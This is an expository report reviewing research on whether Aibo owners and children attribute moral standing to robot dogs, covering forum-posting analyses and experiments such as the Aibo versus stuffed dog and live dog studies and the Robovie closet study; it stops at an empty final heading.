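# Studies of whether Aibo owners and children grant robot dogs moral standing

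## Aibo and what it means to grant it moral standing

Aibo is a robot dog that Sony first sold in 1999 as entertainment and company for the home. Within a few years, psychologists and computer scientists were using it to study how people regard a machine that behaves like a pet. They read owners' posts in online forums, and they watched and questioned children who played with the robot. Later, reports from Japan described funerals for Aibos that nobody could repair. Much of this work bears on whether people grant Aibo moral standing or only find it fun, lifelike and lovable. Something has moral standing if it can itself be wronged, so that its treatment matters for its own sake.

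This report covers whether people grant Aibo moral standing, which is separate from whether Aibo deserves it. In *The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?*, an essay on companion robots, Donath (2018) assumes that such machines feel nothing. A person can still have a moral attitude toward Aibo, meaning a belief or disposition that treats it as having moral standing, whether or not it does.

### What the robot could do

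The first model, the ERS-110, stood about 27 centimetres tall and weighed about 1.4 kilograms. Sony's launch announcement (1999) lists 18 degrees of freedom, or independent joint movements: three in each leg, three in the head, two in the tail and one in the mouth. A camera detected shapes and colours, and a touch sensor registered whether the robot had been petted or hit. Green lamps signalled happiness and red ones anger. The robot also played fetch with a pink ball, according to the Hong Kong museum M+ (*Sony 'AIBO' entertainment robot, model ERS-110*). It could find a ball on its own and kick or head-butt it, according to *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), a study of children and a humanoid robot which also discusses the earlier Aibo research.

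The second-generation Aibo, the ERS-210, recognised its name and had extra lamps on its face and tail and extra touch sensors on its chin and back, according to a trade notice, *Sony débuts latest AIBO entertainment robot in the USA*. Kahn, Friedman and colleagues gave this model to young children in *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children* (2004). They picked out four properties that set it apart from older toys: it was autonomous (it started actions by itself), adaptive (it acted in response to its surroundings), personified (it had the persona of an animal) and embodied (its computing was inside a body rather than on a desktop).

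Aibo's "emotions" were internal states in its software. As Donath explains, these states combined with sensor input to trigger actions, on a model that the engineers borrowed from the study of animal motivation. An owner who held out a hand would probably get a paw to shake, but the robot might also hesitate or ignore the hand, depending on its recent history. Owners could reinforce some behaviours and discourage others, so two Aibos grew less alike over time. The designers made Aibo react at once to a loud noise but pause before certain other responses, as if it were thinking. But they kept its look plainly mechanical, partly to lower people's expectations.

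In 2004 The Christian Science Monitor described an Aibo that became "happy" enough to do tricks after a pat on the head. After a whack on the nose, it seemed hurt and learned not to repeat what it had done. Unlike a stuffed dog, an Aibo reacts to being hit in a way that looks like a reason to stop.

### From launch to the end of production

Sony put 5,000 Aibos on sale on 1 June 1999, 3,000 of them in Japan at 250,000 yen and 2,000 in the United States at $2,500. According to Donath, the Japanese batch sold out in 17 seconds. New models followed, and by January 2006 Sony had sold more than 150,000 robots worldwide. That month it said it would stop making them by March, as part of a restructuring that also shrank its robot development unit, according to *Sony to stop producing AIBO, the robot dog* (2006). Sony continued to provide repairs and spare parts until 2014. After that, owners had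 to turn to private repairers, who came to depend on parts from other broken Aibos.

Sony revived the line in 2018 with the ERS-1000, a rounder dog with expressive eyes, a camera in its nose and a subscription service that stores its "memories" online. Sony sold 20,000 in six months, according to Japan Today's *Sony discontinues Japan sales of robot puppy aibo* (2026). On 25 June 2026 Sony said it would end sales in Japan when stocks ran out. Repairs and parts would continue, and at that point marketing in the United States would too, The Straits Times reported in *Sony to end sales of robot pet dog Aibo in Japan* (2026). By 27 November the robots were "all sold out and no longer in production", according to *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Sony now takes back Aibos from owners who have to part with them, repairs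 and upgrades them, and places them in hospitals and other facilities.

The forum study and the experiments with children all predate 2018, so they concern the earlier, more angular and less capable robots. An owner whose old Aibo fails today is also in a different position from an ERS-1000 owner, because Sony has promised to keep repairing the ERS-1000.

### Four attitudes that can come apart

People who talk warmly about an Aibo may be doing any of four things.

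Owners and children may anthropomorphize Aibo, which means attributing human or animal mental and social traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that may lack them. Aibo makes this very easy. Donath points out that a sewing needle or a pair of glasses seems to have a personality only if the user does some imaginative work, while the user of a social robot merely has to go along with what the designers built. Since people also say that a chess program wants their queen, a remark like "he wants his ball" is weak evidence of a considered belief about Aibo's mind, and even weaker evidence of a belief about its moral standing.

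Owners and children may treat Aibo as a companion by talking to it, playing with it, and taking comfort from its presence. A child who spends half an hour with an Aibo in a hospital waiting room has company but may never think about the robot again.

People may be attached to Aibo without taking a moral attitude toward it. Attachment is an emotional bond that makes a person value an object's company and fear its loss. People form such bonds with things they have named, machines that need coaxing, and things that have changed through long use, and on Donath's account Aibo combines all of these. Kahn, Friedman and colleagues give the example of someone who has owned a car for decades and cries when it goes to the junkyard. They call this a "derivative form of caring" because, in their view, it rests on the owner's projecting life and personality onto the car. But some of these drivers may project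 nothing onto the car and cry only because they miss it.

Finally, people may hold that Aibo can be wronged, even if they feel no attachment to it. Most people think it wrong to kick a stranger's dog, and someone who has never owned an Aibo could think the same about kicking one. People who believe this often also attribute a mind to Aibo, because the usual reason for thinking that a thing can be wronged is that it can suffer. But a person may think Aibo is intelligent without thinking that this matters morally, or think it has no feelings and still believe that it deserves respect.

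Suppose that an owner's Aibo from 2003 has stopped moving, no repairer has managed to revive it, and she refuses to put it in the bin. Her refusal could have any of these explanations:

- It cost her well over a thousand dollars, and she hates waste.
- Its motors could keep somebody else's Aibo going.
- It reminds her of the years when she played with it every evening.
- Her son loves it and would be heartbroken.
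- She does not want to become the sort of person who can drop a thing with a dog's face into the rubbish.
- She feels that it would be frightened or lonely there.
- She is sure that it feels nothing, but thinks that after ten years of company she owes it a better end.

She treats Aibo as something she could wrong only if she fears for the robot or feels indebted to it. The other reasons on the list for treating it well are indirect, meaning that they rest on something other than the robot itself, such as its price, its owner's feelings or the character of the person handling it. Some indirect reasons are still moral. The son's grief matters morally, for example, but the wrong would be done to him rather than to Aibo.

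The argument that we should be kind to animals or robots for the sake of our own character has a long history. Immanuel Kant argued that a man who shoots his dog when it can no longer serve him breaks no duty to the dog, but damages in himself the humanity he owes to other people. Donath reports a milder argument about robots: compassion grows stronger with practice, so it may be good to encourage a child who nurses an electronic pet, whether or not the pet can feel anything. Someone persuaded by this could treat an Aibo very tenderly for a lifetime without granting it moral standing, and her behavior would look the same as that of an owner who did grant it.

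### When a judgement counts as a moral one

Researchers therefore need a way to tell these reasons apart. The most explicit one comes from a 2012 study by Kahn and colleagues. An experimenter interrupted a game between a child and the humanoid robot Robovie and shut the robot in a closet while it protested that this was unfair and that it was scared. An interviewer then asked the child about what had happened. Following Elliot Turiel, a developmental psychologist known for work on how children separate moral rules from conventions, the team counted an answer as a moral judgement only if it met three conditions.

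It had to be prescriptive, that is, to state what people ought or ought not to do. For example, "It's not all right to have put Robovie in the closet" qualifies, but "I felt sorry for him" does not.

The child's judgment had to hold in other places, whatever the local custom. The interviewer asked the child to imagine a faraway country where people put robots in closets all the time, and to say whether it would be all right there. This question screens out judgments based only on convention. For example, a child may say that nobody should wear pyjamas to school but agree that it would be fine in a country where everyone does.

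The child also had to justify the judgment in terms of harm, fairness or justice, for instance by saying that Robovie was afraid of the closet and so suffered when the experimenter put it there.

Applied to the broken Aibo, these conditions rule out the owner who dislikes waste and the one who is only sad, but they do not by themselves rule out the one who thinks of her son. She can say that binning the robot would be wrong in any country because it would harm a child. That is a moral judgement, but it gives the robot no standing, because standing requires the harm or unfairness to fall on the robot. Kahn and colleagues therefore credited only justifications that concerned fairness to Robovie or Robovie's own well-being.

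In one of the earlier Aibo experiments, interviewers asked children whether it was OK to throw Aibo in the garbage or to destroy it if they no longer liked it, and counted "not OK" as a sign of moral standing. But, as the 2012 paper concedes, a child could say the same of an expensive computer. To address this, the researchers asked children for their reasons. They also used a story in which aliens land on an Earth with no people left, only robots like Robovie, and lock the robots away, put them to work, sell them or crush them. Because there are no humans in the story, a child who objects cannot be worrying about an owner's property or feelings. This removes the most obvious indirect reasons for objecting, though a child could still think that crushing a good robot is a waste.

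The strict test requires people to put their reasons into words and stick to them under questioning. A four-year-old may be unable to do this, and a forum member has no occasion to. The test may well therefore undercount the people who grant Aibo moral standing, while a blunt question probably overcounts them.

### Being wronged and being blamed

Philosophers call a being that can be wronged a moral patient and a being that can do wrong a moral agent. An ordinary adult is both, but a baby is only a moral patient, because nobody sensibly blames it for anything. The early Aibo research treated whether Aibo can be wronged and whether it can do wrong as one question. In the forum study, *Hardware companions?* (2003), Friedman, Kahn and Hagman grouped the ideas that Aibo deserves respect, that it has rights, and that it "can be held morally accountable for action" under moral standing. In a 2007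 paper on how to measure success in building humanlike robots, Kahn and six co-authors listed "intrinsic moral value" and "moral accountability" as separate benchmarks.

It is easy to confuse scolding an Aibo with granting it moral standing, because scolding is part of how the product works. Sony advertised a robot whose behaviour its owner could shape by praise and scolding. An owner who tells her Aibo that it is a bad dog may be blaming it, playing, or training it as Sony intended. We can't infer from any of these whether she thinks she could wrong it.

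### What each kind of evidence can reveal

Spontaneous writing has the advantage that when an owner says Aibo has rights, no researcher suggested the idea. An owner's silence is much harder to interpret, because people seldom state moral views about their pets even when they hold them. Nobody can ask a forum member what a remark meant or whether it was a joke, and people who join an Aibo forum are likely to be fonder of the robot than most buyers.

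Interviews, unlike writing, allow follow-up questions, so they are the only method here that can systematically check all three of Turiel's conditions. But the interviewer raises the subject, and a child who had never wondered whether it is wrong to hit a robot now has to say something. Children may also be pretending when they answer. Severson and Carlson (2010) ask whether children are behaving "as" or behaving "as if". When a child attributed a feeling to a robot dinosaur, the psychologist Rachel Severson checked by asking whether the child had to pretend that this was so.

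Observing behaviour is especially useful with the youngest children because it depends less than interviews do on what they can put into words. It can show that a child expects a response from Aibo or is wary of it, but not why. A child who handles the robot gently may want to spare its feelings, may be taking care of an adult's expensive property, or may distrust a hard plastic object that moves by itself. Kahn and colleagues argue that behaviour and interviews together are stronger evidence than either alone, which seems right up to a point. If a child says that hitting hurts the robot and also avoids hitting it, each observation makes the other more credible, but a child playing a consistent game of pretend would also say and do both.

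Mourning practices are good evidence that owners had a real bond with their Aibos, because the mourners are adults who owned the robots for years and put effort, and sometimes money, into mourning them. It is harder to tell from these practices what kind of bond it was. An owner might attend an Aibo's funeral to honour the robot, but also to find comfort, to follow custom or to mark the end of a period in their life.

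## What Aibo owners wrote in online forums

For *Hardware companions?*, Friedman, Kahn and Hagman analysed 6,438 postings from three well-established Aibo discussion forums. According to Melson, Kahn and colleagues (2009), in *Robotic Pets in Human Lives*, the postings came from 182 people, all adult owners. The researchers coded the postings by sorting statements into predefined categories and counting them. The shares of owners in each category add up to far more than 100%, so many owners must appear in more than one.

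| Category | What an owner might write | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Technological essences | Aibo is a machine or a piece of technology | 75% |
| Lifelike essences | Aibo has eyes and ears, or is like a living dog | 49% |
| Mental states | Aibo wants or feels something | 60% |
| Social rapport | Aibo is a companion or one of the family | 59% |
| Moral standing | Aibo deserves respect, has rights or can be blamed | 12% |

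### Twelve percent of what?

If these are shares of people, 12% is about 22 owners. If they are shares of postings, 12% could be more than 770 messages, and a few prolific writers could have produced most of them. Later accounts differ on this. In their 2012 recap, Kahn and colleagues give the four larger figures as shares of members but the 12% as a share of postings, probably by mistake. According to the abstract of the 2003 paper, "participants" seldom attributed moral standing to Aibo, and the five figures look like the results of a single count. The recap also gives 48% instead of 49% for lifelike essences. Most likely, then, about 22 of the 182 owners wrote something that the researchers coded as moral.

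On that reading, 60% of owners wrote as if Aibo had mental states, and only 12% wrote anything that the researchers counted as granting it moral standing. So at least 48% attributed mental states to Aibo but not moral standing, although the average member contributed 35 postings.

Kahn, Friedman and Hagman published a preliminary version of the study in 2002. It reported the same 60% and 59%, for what they then called agency and social standing, but gave a single figure of 79% for "essences". If that 79% is the share of owners who described Aibo as technology, as lifelike or as both, then 45% described it as both (75 + 49 − 79). In that case, nearly all the owners who described Aibo as lifelike also described it as technology.

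### A friend, but not a moral claim

One owner's posting about an Aibo called Spaz shows how the categories combine. The owner loves Spaz and often tells him so. The technology first attracted the owner, who now cares about Spaz "as a pal", thinks of him as part of the family and feels better with him around when things are going badly. The owner describes Spaz as "more of a person to me" than a toy, but is unsure how strong this attachment is.

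Kahn and colleagues quote the posting as an example of someone who recognises Aibo as a technology and still has a social relationship with it. But the owner doesn't write that anyone has obligations to Spaz, or that it would be wrong to sell him, hit him or leave him switched off in a cupboard. The only benefit the owner mentions is their own.

A few warm sentences seem to me too little to show that owners gave Aibo moral standing. One could argue that they do show it, because love normally includes wanting good things for the loved one's own sake, and calling something a person already implies that we owe it something.

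 The owner's contrast is with a toy, and people can stop seeing a thing as a toy without concluding that it can be wronged.

Other members came much closer to a moral claim. In *What is a human?*, Kahn, Ishiguro and colleagues (2007) quote an owner who was working away from home more and more, had no time to play with the robot, and wrote that "he deserves more than that". They also quote two members reacting to a television programme in which someone threw an Aibo into the garbage. One called this "awful and mean" and felt sorry for the "poor puppy". The other compared it to putting puppies in a bag and burying them.

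The absent owner's remark is the better evidence because it is about what the robot itself is owed, and no other person has an obvious stake. The comparison with buried puppies also treats the act as wrong because of what happens to the victim. But an enthusiast might be outraged to see anyone throw away a rare and expensive machine, just as a guitarist might hate to see a good guitar smashed on stage. Nobody questioned the forum members further, so we don't know which of them had only indirect reasons like this one.

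The moral category was also broad. Besides statements about respect, rights and blame, the 2012 recap lists statements about moral regard for Aibo and about caring for it. Kahn and colleagues give no separate figures for any of the five. *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?*, a 2004 article in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that under 10% of owners indicated that their Aibo had rights or could be blamed. This figure may be a partial breakdown, or just a loose version of the 12% total. If it is a partial breakdown, some of the 12% wrote only about respect, regard or care.

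Owners who only blamed their Aibo were not necessarily treating it as something that could be wronged. "Care" is ambiguous too, since people also take good care of cars. So at most 12% of owners, and probably fewer, wrote that Aibo could be wronged.

### What the other 88 percent believed

The finding that few participants engaged with Aibo in moral terms does not show that the remaining owners thought it had no moral standing. The University of Washington's *Researchers studying whether a robot dog is kids' best friend* (2002), a press release about the team's work, draws that conclusion. It reports the finding, then states in the next sentence that people "didn't believe" that Aibo deserves respect or has rights.

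The postings don't show whether owners who never mentioned moral standing rejected the idea, accepted it without comment or never thought about it. People also use forums mostly to get help and swap news. By the 2012 account, a little over 3,000 postings were about members' relationships with their Aibos, which would be about half of the total. Owners mention what an Aibo wants whenever they describe its day, but they discuss what people owe it only when something prompts them, such as a neglected robot or one in a bin on television.

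It is hard to say whether the 12% for Aibo is high or low without a baseline, such as the same figure for a forum of living dogs' owners. Almost all of those owners presumably think that a dog can be wronged, but few may ever write it in threads about food, training and vets' bills. The 12% would look remarkably high if coders found moral statements from 15% of them, but low if they found 80%. Interviewers who asked children moral questions directly got much higher figures, which also suggests that the method matters a great deal.

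Forum members are probably unusually fond of the robot, so the figure likely overestimates how many owners in general would volunteer a moral remark. It may still greatly underestimate how many hold a moral attitude.

The researchers' larger conclusions depend on the stronger reading of the 12% figure. *Social and moral relationships with robotic others* draws on the forum study to argue that people respond to robots quickly and powerfully in social terms, but that the relationship is psychologically impoverished, "especially from a moral perspective". The researchers worried that people, especially children, would come to accept companionship without the responsibilities that a live animal brings. There are good reasons for this worry apart from the 12%, since an Aibo needs no food or walks and its owner can put it in a closet before going skiing. But the fact that an Aibo needs so little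 care tells us little about what owners think they owe it.

### Aibo, the Roomba and the iPad

Fink, Mubin and colleagues (2011), in *Roomba is not a Robot; AIBO is still Alive!*, tested whether people write this way about any gadget they like by comparing forums about Aibo, the Roomba (a robot vacuum cleaner) and the iPad. They took 250 postings for each device, divided them into shorter passages, and coded each passage as anthropomorphic or not. A passage counted as anthropomorphic if the writer gave the device a name, a gender, a feeling, an intention or a place in the family.

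The anthropomorphic share was 55.9% for Aibo, 11.4% for the Roomba and 2.2% for the iPad. The Roomba's share is surprisingly low, since it also moves around the home by itself. Autonomous movement is evidently not enough to make owners write about a machine as if it were alive. Aibo also looks like a dog, responds to its owner and is made only to keep people company, but we can't tell from this comparison which of these matters most.

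Aibo owners often used anthropomorphic language, even in technical discussions. Among passages about technology, 48% on the Aibo forum were anthropomorphic, compared with 10% for the Roomba and 2% for the iPad. When Aibo owners described what they did with the robot, the share reached 95%. An owner can therefore ask for help with a faulty joint and call the robot "she" in the same passage, which fits the overlap in the earlier study.

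Some of this may be only a manner of speaking. Forums can develop their own vocabulary, and a newcomer who reads about everyone else's "puppy" will probably start using the word too. There is also hardly any other word for Aibo's ears. Because the team did not code for moral standing, their results can't establish what the 12% means, but they do make it harder to dismiss the 60% who attributed mental states to Aibo as people who would write the same about a tablet.

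### Do owners have to be mistaken?

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher then at the University of Melbourne, thought that affection for a robot pet usually involves an error. In *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), he argued against proposals to give such robots to lonely old people. He started from the claim that Aibo experiences nothing, although Sony marketed it as having "real emotions and instincts". In his view, a living dog can be a companion because it has experiences to share, and its owner can feel loved because the dog really is affectionate, while Aibo only imitates affection.

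Sparrow grants that a good enough imitation could produce all the same feelings in the owner, but he argues that we value such feelings because we value the relationships they come from. He compares the robot to a virtual reality machine that convinces bedridden grandparents they are going to balls and on skiing trips. They might be delighted, but few people would think this an acceptable answer to their loneliness.

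Sparrow's argument depends most on a psychological claim, that we could love a robot pet only if we believed that it loved us back and that its frolicking and sulking were real happiness and sadness. An owner who loves Aibo as people love dogs must therefore believe something false. He adds that we have a weak duty to ourselves to see the world accurately, and that it is unethical to design robots intending people to become attached to them through false beliefs.

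Three quarters of the owners in the forum study wrote about Aibo as technology. This counts against the idea that owners consciously mistake Aibo for an animal, but Sparrow never claimed that they do. He expected people to know that their pet was a robot, and he suspected that most of Aibo's buyers wanted a cool toy. His claim is about those who say that they love it as they might love a real pet. If they are reporting their feelings accurately, he argues, they must have mistaken beliefs "at a subconscious level". An owner's statement that Aibo is a machine can't refute that.

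This protects the argument but leaves it with little support. The evidence for the hidden belief is the love, which is evidence only if nobody can love a thing without believing that it loves them back. That premise is doubtful, because people weep for characters in novels without believing, at any level that affects what they do, that someone has died. Peter Danielson, an ethicist at the University of British Columbia, made a related suggestion to The Christian Science Monitor when he described the problem of robot pets as part of an "ethics of fiction and toys".

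Sparrow could answer that this kind of affection is harmless but isn't companionship. He allows that people may enjoy a robot as they enjoy a television or a spinning top, love it as they might love a car, and even grieve for it because of the memories attached to it. But he objects to treating it as a real pet. Spaz's owner is hard to place on this scheme. The owner's phrase "more of a person" sounds like the error Sparrow has in mind, but a favourite film can also provide comfort on a bad day.

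Better support for Sparrow comes from outside the forums. Genie Boutchia, an owner in Massachusetts, told the Monitor that she felt guilty when she played with her two newer Aibos and left out the oldest, Lila. When a buyer offered $850 for Lila, she felt even guiltier and decided not to sell. She also said she knew that Lila had no feelings. Her guilt makes sense if some part of her believes that Lila minds. It could equally be a habit from living with people and animals that persists without any such belief, much as people flinch at a film of a falling rock.

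The Monitor's reporter drew the opposite conclusion from Sparrow's, writing that owners always seem to remember, consciously or subconsciously, that their pets are machines. Forum postings can't show which of them is right about the subconscious, but they do offer weak evidence. If the 60% who attributed mental states to Aibo had really believed, even unconsciously, that it could be sad or lonely, more of them would probably have written that it was wrong to make it feel that way. Few did, which suggests that many were speaking loosely or playing along with the robot's design.

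## What children said about Aibo and how they treated it

Two experiments on children and Aibo are easy to confuse because largely the same researchers ran them with the same model of Aibo, and both produced much higher figures for moral standing than the 12% from the owners' forums. But the first compared Aibo with a stuffed dog and the second with a live dog, which greatly affects what the figures mean.

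### Aibo and a stuffed dog

Kahn and colleagues ran the first experiment in 2001 and 2002, and published a short report in 2004 and a full one in 2006. They studied 80 preschoolers, half aged 34 to 50 months and half 58 to 74 months. Each child spent about 45 minutes in a room with an ERS-210 and a plush dog of roughly the same size, called Shanti. The child played freely with each dog for a few minutes, then kept playing while an interviewer asked questions.

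To keep the sessions short, the researchers randomly split the children into two groups. One group answered questions about biology and mental states, such as whether Aibo would eat a dog biscuit or could feel happy. The other group, about 40 children, answered questions about friendship and moral standing. The moral questions included "Do you think it's OK that I hit AIBO?" and one about whether it was OK to leave Aibo alone for a week.

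Averaged over several questions, 63% of the children gave answers that favoured moral standing for Aibo, and 67% did so for the stuffed dog. These averages don't show how many children consistently held that Aibo could be wronged. With about 40 children, the difference between the two dogs is one or two children per question.

These answers give no reason to think that preschoolers saw the robot as having more moral standing than a plush toy. The children may have thought that both could be wronged, or they may have been pretending with both. They may also have been applying a rule they heard every day at nursery, such as "no hitting", to anything with a face.

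The children's behaviour toward the two dogs was very different, however. The researchers coded everything that all 80 children did with each dog:

| Behaviour | Aibo | Stuffed dog |
|---|---|---|
| Affection, such as petting, kissing or hugging | 294 | 310 |
| Exploration, such as inspecting the body | 221 | 150 |
| Apprehension, such as startling or backing away | 143 | 1 |
| Mistreatment, such as thumping or throwing | 39 | 184 |
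| Animating the dog, such as hopping it along | 20 | 207 |
| Attempts at reciprocity, such as offering a ball and expecting a kick | 683 | 180 |

Kahn and colleagues argued that these differences count against the idea that the children were just playing pretend with both dogs. The differences do show that the children could tell a robot from a toy. But children pretending that both dogs had feelings would still play with them differently, because Aibo walks by itself, while a plush dog can't chase a ball unless a child moves it.

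### Were the children gentle, or careful?

The figures for mistreatment seem to be the best evidence here of a moral attitude toward Aibo. *Can mechanical pets teach kids life lessons* (2002), a University of Washington press release about the study, describes children tossing, squishing and sitting on stuffed animals but stroking Aibo's back and petting it behind the ears, much as they would a real dog.

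However, rough play is easier and safer with a plush toy. Children can't squish a hard plastic robot, and a child who throws one may hurt herself or get into trouble with the adult sitting next to her. The 143 signs of apprehension also suggest that some children were afraid of Aibo. Kahn and colleagues themselves interpreted the flinching as evidence that the children thought Aibo might be a threat, which would be enough reason to handle it carefully.

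Fear can't be the whole explanation, because the children were about as affectionate with Aibo as with the stuffed dog. But affection doesn't establish moral regard either, since the children were affectionate with the stuffed dog and still thumped it on the floor. It would help to repeat the experiment with a hard, expensive-looking toy dog that doesn't move. If children threw that toy around too, caution about property would be a poor explanation of how they treated Aibo. It would also help to know whether the children who said hitting Aibo was wrong handled it more gently than those who said hitting it was fine.

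Attempts at reciprocity made up about half of what the children did with Aibo. This surprised Kahn and colleagues because, in theories of moral development, concern for fairness and for others' welfare begins with give and take. But a child who puts a ball in front of Aibo and says "Kick it!" needs only to expect a response, as children also do from video games.

### Aibo and a live dog

Melson, Kahn and colleagues observed and interviewed 72 children in three age groups (7 to 9, 10 to 12 and 13 to 15) for *Children's behavior toward and understanding of robotic and living dogs* (2009). Each child spent 45 minutes playing with an Aibo and 45 minutes playing with an Australian Shepherd. On average, 76% of the children gave answers that favoured moral standing for Aibo, and 86% did so for the live dog.

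*Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot* (Shen, 2015), a dissertation that reviews the earlier Aibo work, reports that all of the children said the Australian Shepherd was alive, but only 21% said so of Aibo. They spent more time touching the live dog and staying within arm's reach of it than they did with Aibo. But *What do children make of robot dogs* (Jarrett, 2009), written for the British Psychological Society, reports that they were as likely to give commands to Aibo as to the dog, and that nearly half petted the robot gently at least once.

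Jarrett also reports that the children were no more likely to say it was OK to hit Aibo than to hit the live dog. If they took the question to be about the victim, they judged hitting a robot that most of them thought was not alive the same as hitting an animal. But many preschoolers had also objected to mistreating a stuffed dog, so the older children may have been objecting to hitting in general. The second experiment had no stuffed dog, so it could not show whether Aibo's 76% was closer to the figure for an animal or for a toy.

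Within this experiment, older children tended to see Aibo as less real. The 76% and the preschoolers' 63% probably don't measure the same thing, because the questions differed, so the higher figure may not mean that belief in Aibo's moral standing grows with age.

In a small, longer-running pilot study in Zurich, Ribi, Yokoyama and Turner visited 14 children aged three to six every week, first with a live dog for eleven weeks and then with an Aibo for eleven weeks (*Comparison of Children's Behavior toward Sony's Robotic Dog AIBO*, 2008). The children refused 18.2% of the sessions with the dog and 30.5% of those with Aibo, but those who took part approached Aibo more often than the dog. Because Aibo always came second, some children may have refused because they were bored with the visits.

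### The child who thinks Aibo is too expensive to throw away

The researchers soon had doubts about their own moral questions. In their 2009 synthesis of the forum study and the two experiments, Melson and colleagues wrote that the finding on moral standing "remained difficult to interpret". One reason, Kahn and colleagues wrote in 2012, is that a child may object to throwing Aibo in the garbage or destroying it only because she dislikes waste. Two of the five moral questions in the live-dog experiment were about these acts.

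Suppose a ten-year-old says it is not OK to throw Aibo in the garbage because it cost $1,500. Under the old method, the researchers would count her "not OK" as granting Aibo moral standing and include it in the 76%.

She would do worse under the three conditions for a moral judgement that Kahn and colleagues adopted in 2012. She meets the first because she says what people ought not to do. She may meet the second, if she thinks that throwing away a good robot would be wrong even in a country where everyone does it. But she fails the third because her reason is Aibo's price rather than any harm or unfairness to it. She would have passed if she had said that Aibo would be lonely in the bin, and that throwing it away would still be wrong in the other country.

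### The robot in the closet

Kahn and colleagues applied these conditions in their study of Robovie, the humanoid robot that protested when an experimenter shut it in a closet. They tested 90 children, 30 each at ages 9, 12 and 15. Before Robovie was put in the closet, each child spent about 15 minutes with it. During that time, Robovie showed the child an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug.

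Afterwards, 54% of the children objected to what the experimenter had done to Robovie, but only 31% met all three conditions. When the interviewer asked about putting a person in the closet, the figures were 98% and 74%. Every child thought it was fine to put a broom there.

The stricter scoring therefore excluded more than two fifths of the children who had objected on the simple question. It also excluded about a quarter of those who objected to shutting a person in the closet, and those children presumably think that people can be wronged, so the 31% is probably too low. Shen suggests that the closet was too mild a harm. *Unfairness isn't morally wrong to preschoolers (or adults) in most cases* (DeJong, 2026) describes experiments consistent with this, in which four-year-olds often did not treat unfairness as a clear moral violation unless the researchers drew attention to the harm.

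Other answers were more favourable to Robovie. For instance, 88% agreed with the robot that it was unfair to stop its turn in the game. Only 11% said a person could not sell Robovie, and 14% said a person could not own it. This is weak evidence against moral standing, since people buy and sell dogs and still think it wrong to hurt them.

In the story about aliens on an Earth without people, 79% of children objected to crushing Robovie and 63% objected to selling it. The second figure is odd because so few had ruled out a sale by people. Some may have taken "can a person sell Robovie?" as a question about what is possible or legal. Others may have felt that the aliens were stealing. The story removes human owners but adds invaders, whom a child can dislike without thinking about the robot's interests.

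These results also can't be applied directly to Aibo. Two people controlled Robovie from the next room, and most of the children believed it was acting on its own. It told them in plain English that it was scared and that the experimenter had hurt its feelings. A child could justify her objection just by repeating what Robovie had said, but Aibo can't give children such reasons.

The study also did not fully deal with pretence. The psychologist Herbert Clark had argued that people treat robots as they treat characters in a play, responding to a depiction without believing in it. Kahn and colleagues replied that the children kept to their views through a long interview. They also cited Rachel Severson's work with a robot dinosaur, saying that her question about pretending had revealed pretence about a stuffed dog but not about the robot. Shen, however, reports that the amount of pretence did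 not differ significantly among the robot, the stuffed animal and the other things Severson asked about, and that Severson concluded her method had probably not measured the children's tendency to pretend. If Shen is right, Severson's work is weaker support than the 2012 paper suggests.

### Hitting a robot and hitting a phone

Shen's own experiment used a clearer harm and a robot that families could actually buy. A humanoid called Momo interacted with each child until an adult, who was working with the researchers, hit it with a book. An interviewer then asked about hitting Momo, a person, a pet and a basic mobile phone. Shen counted an objection as moral only if it met the three conditions and concerned the thing itself, so "Momo's owner will be sad" did not count. The 60 children who met the physical robot answered as follows:

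| Hitting... | "Not all right", ages 8–9 | "Not all right", ages 14–15 | Moral objection, ages 8–9 | Moral objection, ages 14–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a person | 100% | 100% | 97% | 83% |
| a pet | 100% | 100% | 90% | 83% |
| Momo | 100% | 90% | 77% | 30% |
| a basic phone | 70% | 47% | 0% | 0% |

The children's answers about a phone show how serious the problem with the garbage question was. Seventy percent of the younger children said it was not all right to hit a phone, but none of them gave a moral reason on the phone's behalf. Counting "not OK" answers without considering the reasons can therefore give a figure close to Aibo's 76% even for an object that nobody thinks can be wronged.

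But even under strict scoring, more than three quarters of the younger children thought that hitting the robot Momo wronged it. If the interviewers in the live-dog experiment had asked for reasons in the same way, some of the 76% would not have counted, but quite possibly most still would have, at least among the youngest.

The teenagers were much more sceptical. Ninety percent still said it was not all right to hit Momo, but only 30% gave a standard moral reason on the robot's behalf. Shen's broader count, meant to include moral reasoning peculiar to robots, raised the teenagers' figure to 43%. Seven of the 13 teenagers included in this count referred to the robot's artificial emotions.

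Adults often object to hurting robots for indirect reasons too. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), a study of how people react to robot abuse, those who objected to the abuse of a humanoid tended to talk about what it revealed about the abuser. One called it "disrespectful to your own character/soul". When the robot was six-legged and spider-like, people argued more about property and whether it could feel anything.

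### Does the belief fade with age?

In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025) tested 415 children and 156 adults with stories instead of a real robot. In the stories, a boy pushes another boy, a robot or a toy bear to the ground, or calls the victim a mean name. Children rated how much this hurt the victim on a scale from 0 to 3, averaging 2.78 for the boy, 2.40 for the robot and 2.04 for the bear. Adults averaged 2.27, 0.76 and 0.86, rating the robot as hurt no more than the bear.

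In a further experiment, Reinecke and colleagues asked children aged 5 to 10 whether the boy's behaviour was okay. The older the children were, the more acceptable they found it to mistreat the robot compared with the human. Children who denied that a victim could feel hunger or fear were also more likely to find its mistreatment acceptable, which suggests that beliefs about experience explain part of the decline with age. The researchers acknowledge that asking whether something is "okay" has the same weakness here as in the Aibo studies, because they did not ask the children for reasons.

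They also tested whether children would give something up to share with a robot. Each child got four tokens, which they could exchange for a prize or share with a boy, a robot, a toy bear or a rock. The children gave the robot significantly more tokens than the rock, but not significantly more than the bear. Some gave tokens even to the rock, perhaps because an experimenter was watching.

Asking children to compare also avoids the ambiguity of "okay". In *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives*, preschoolers judged rescues of humans and robots. They thought it more appropriate to save a badly behaved human than a badly behaved robot, but made no such distinction when both had behaved well. The study did not measure whether they thought the robots could suffer.

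### A new kind of thing?

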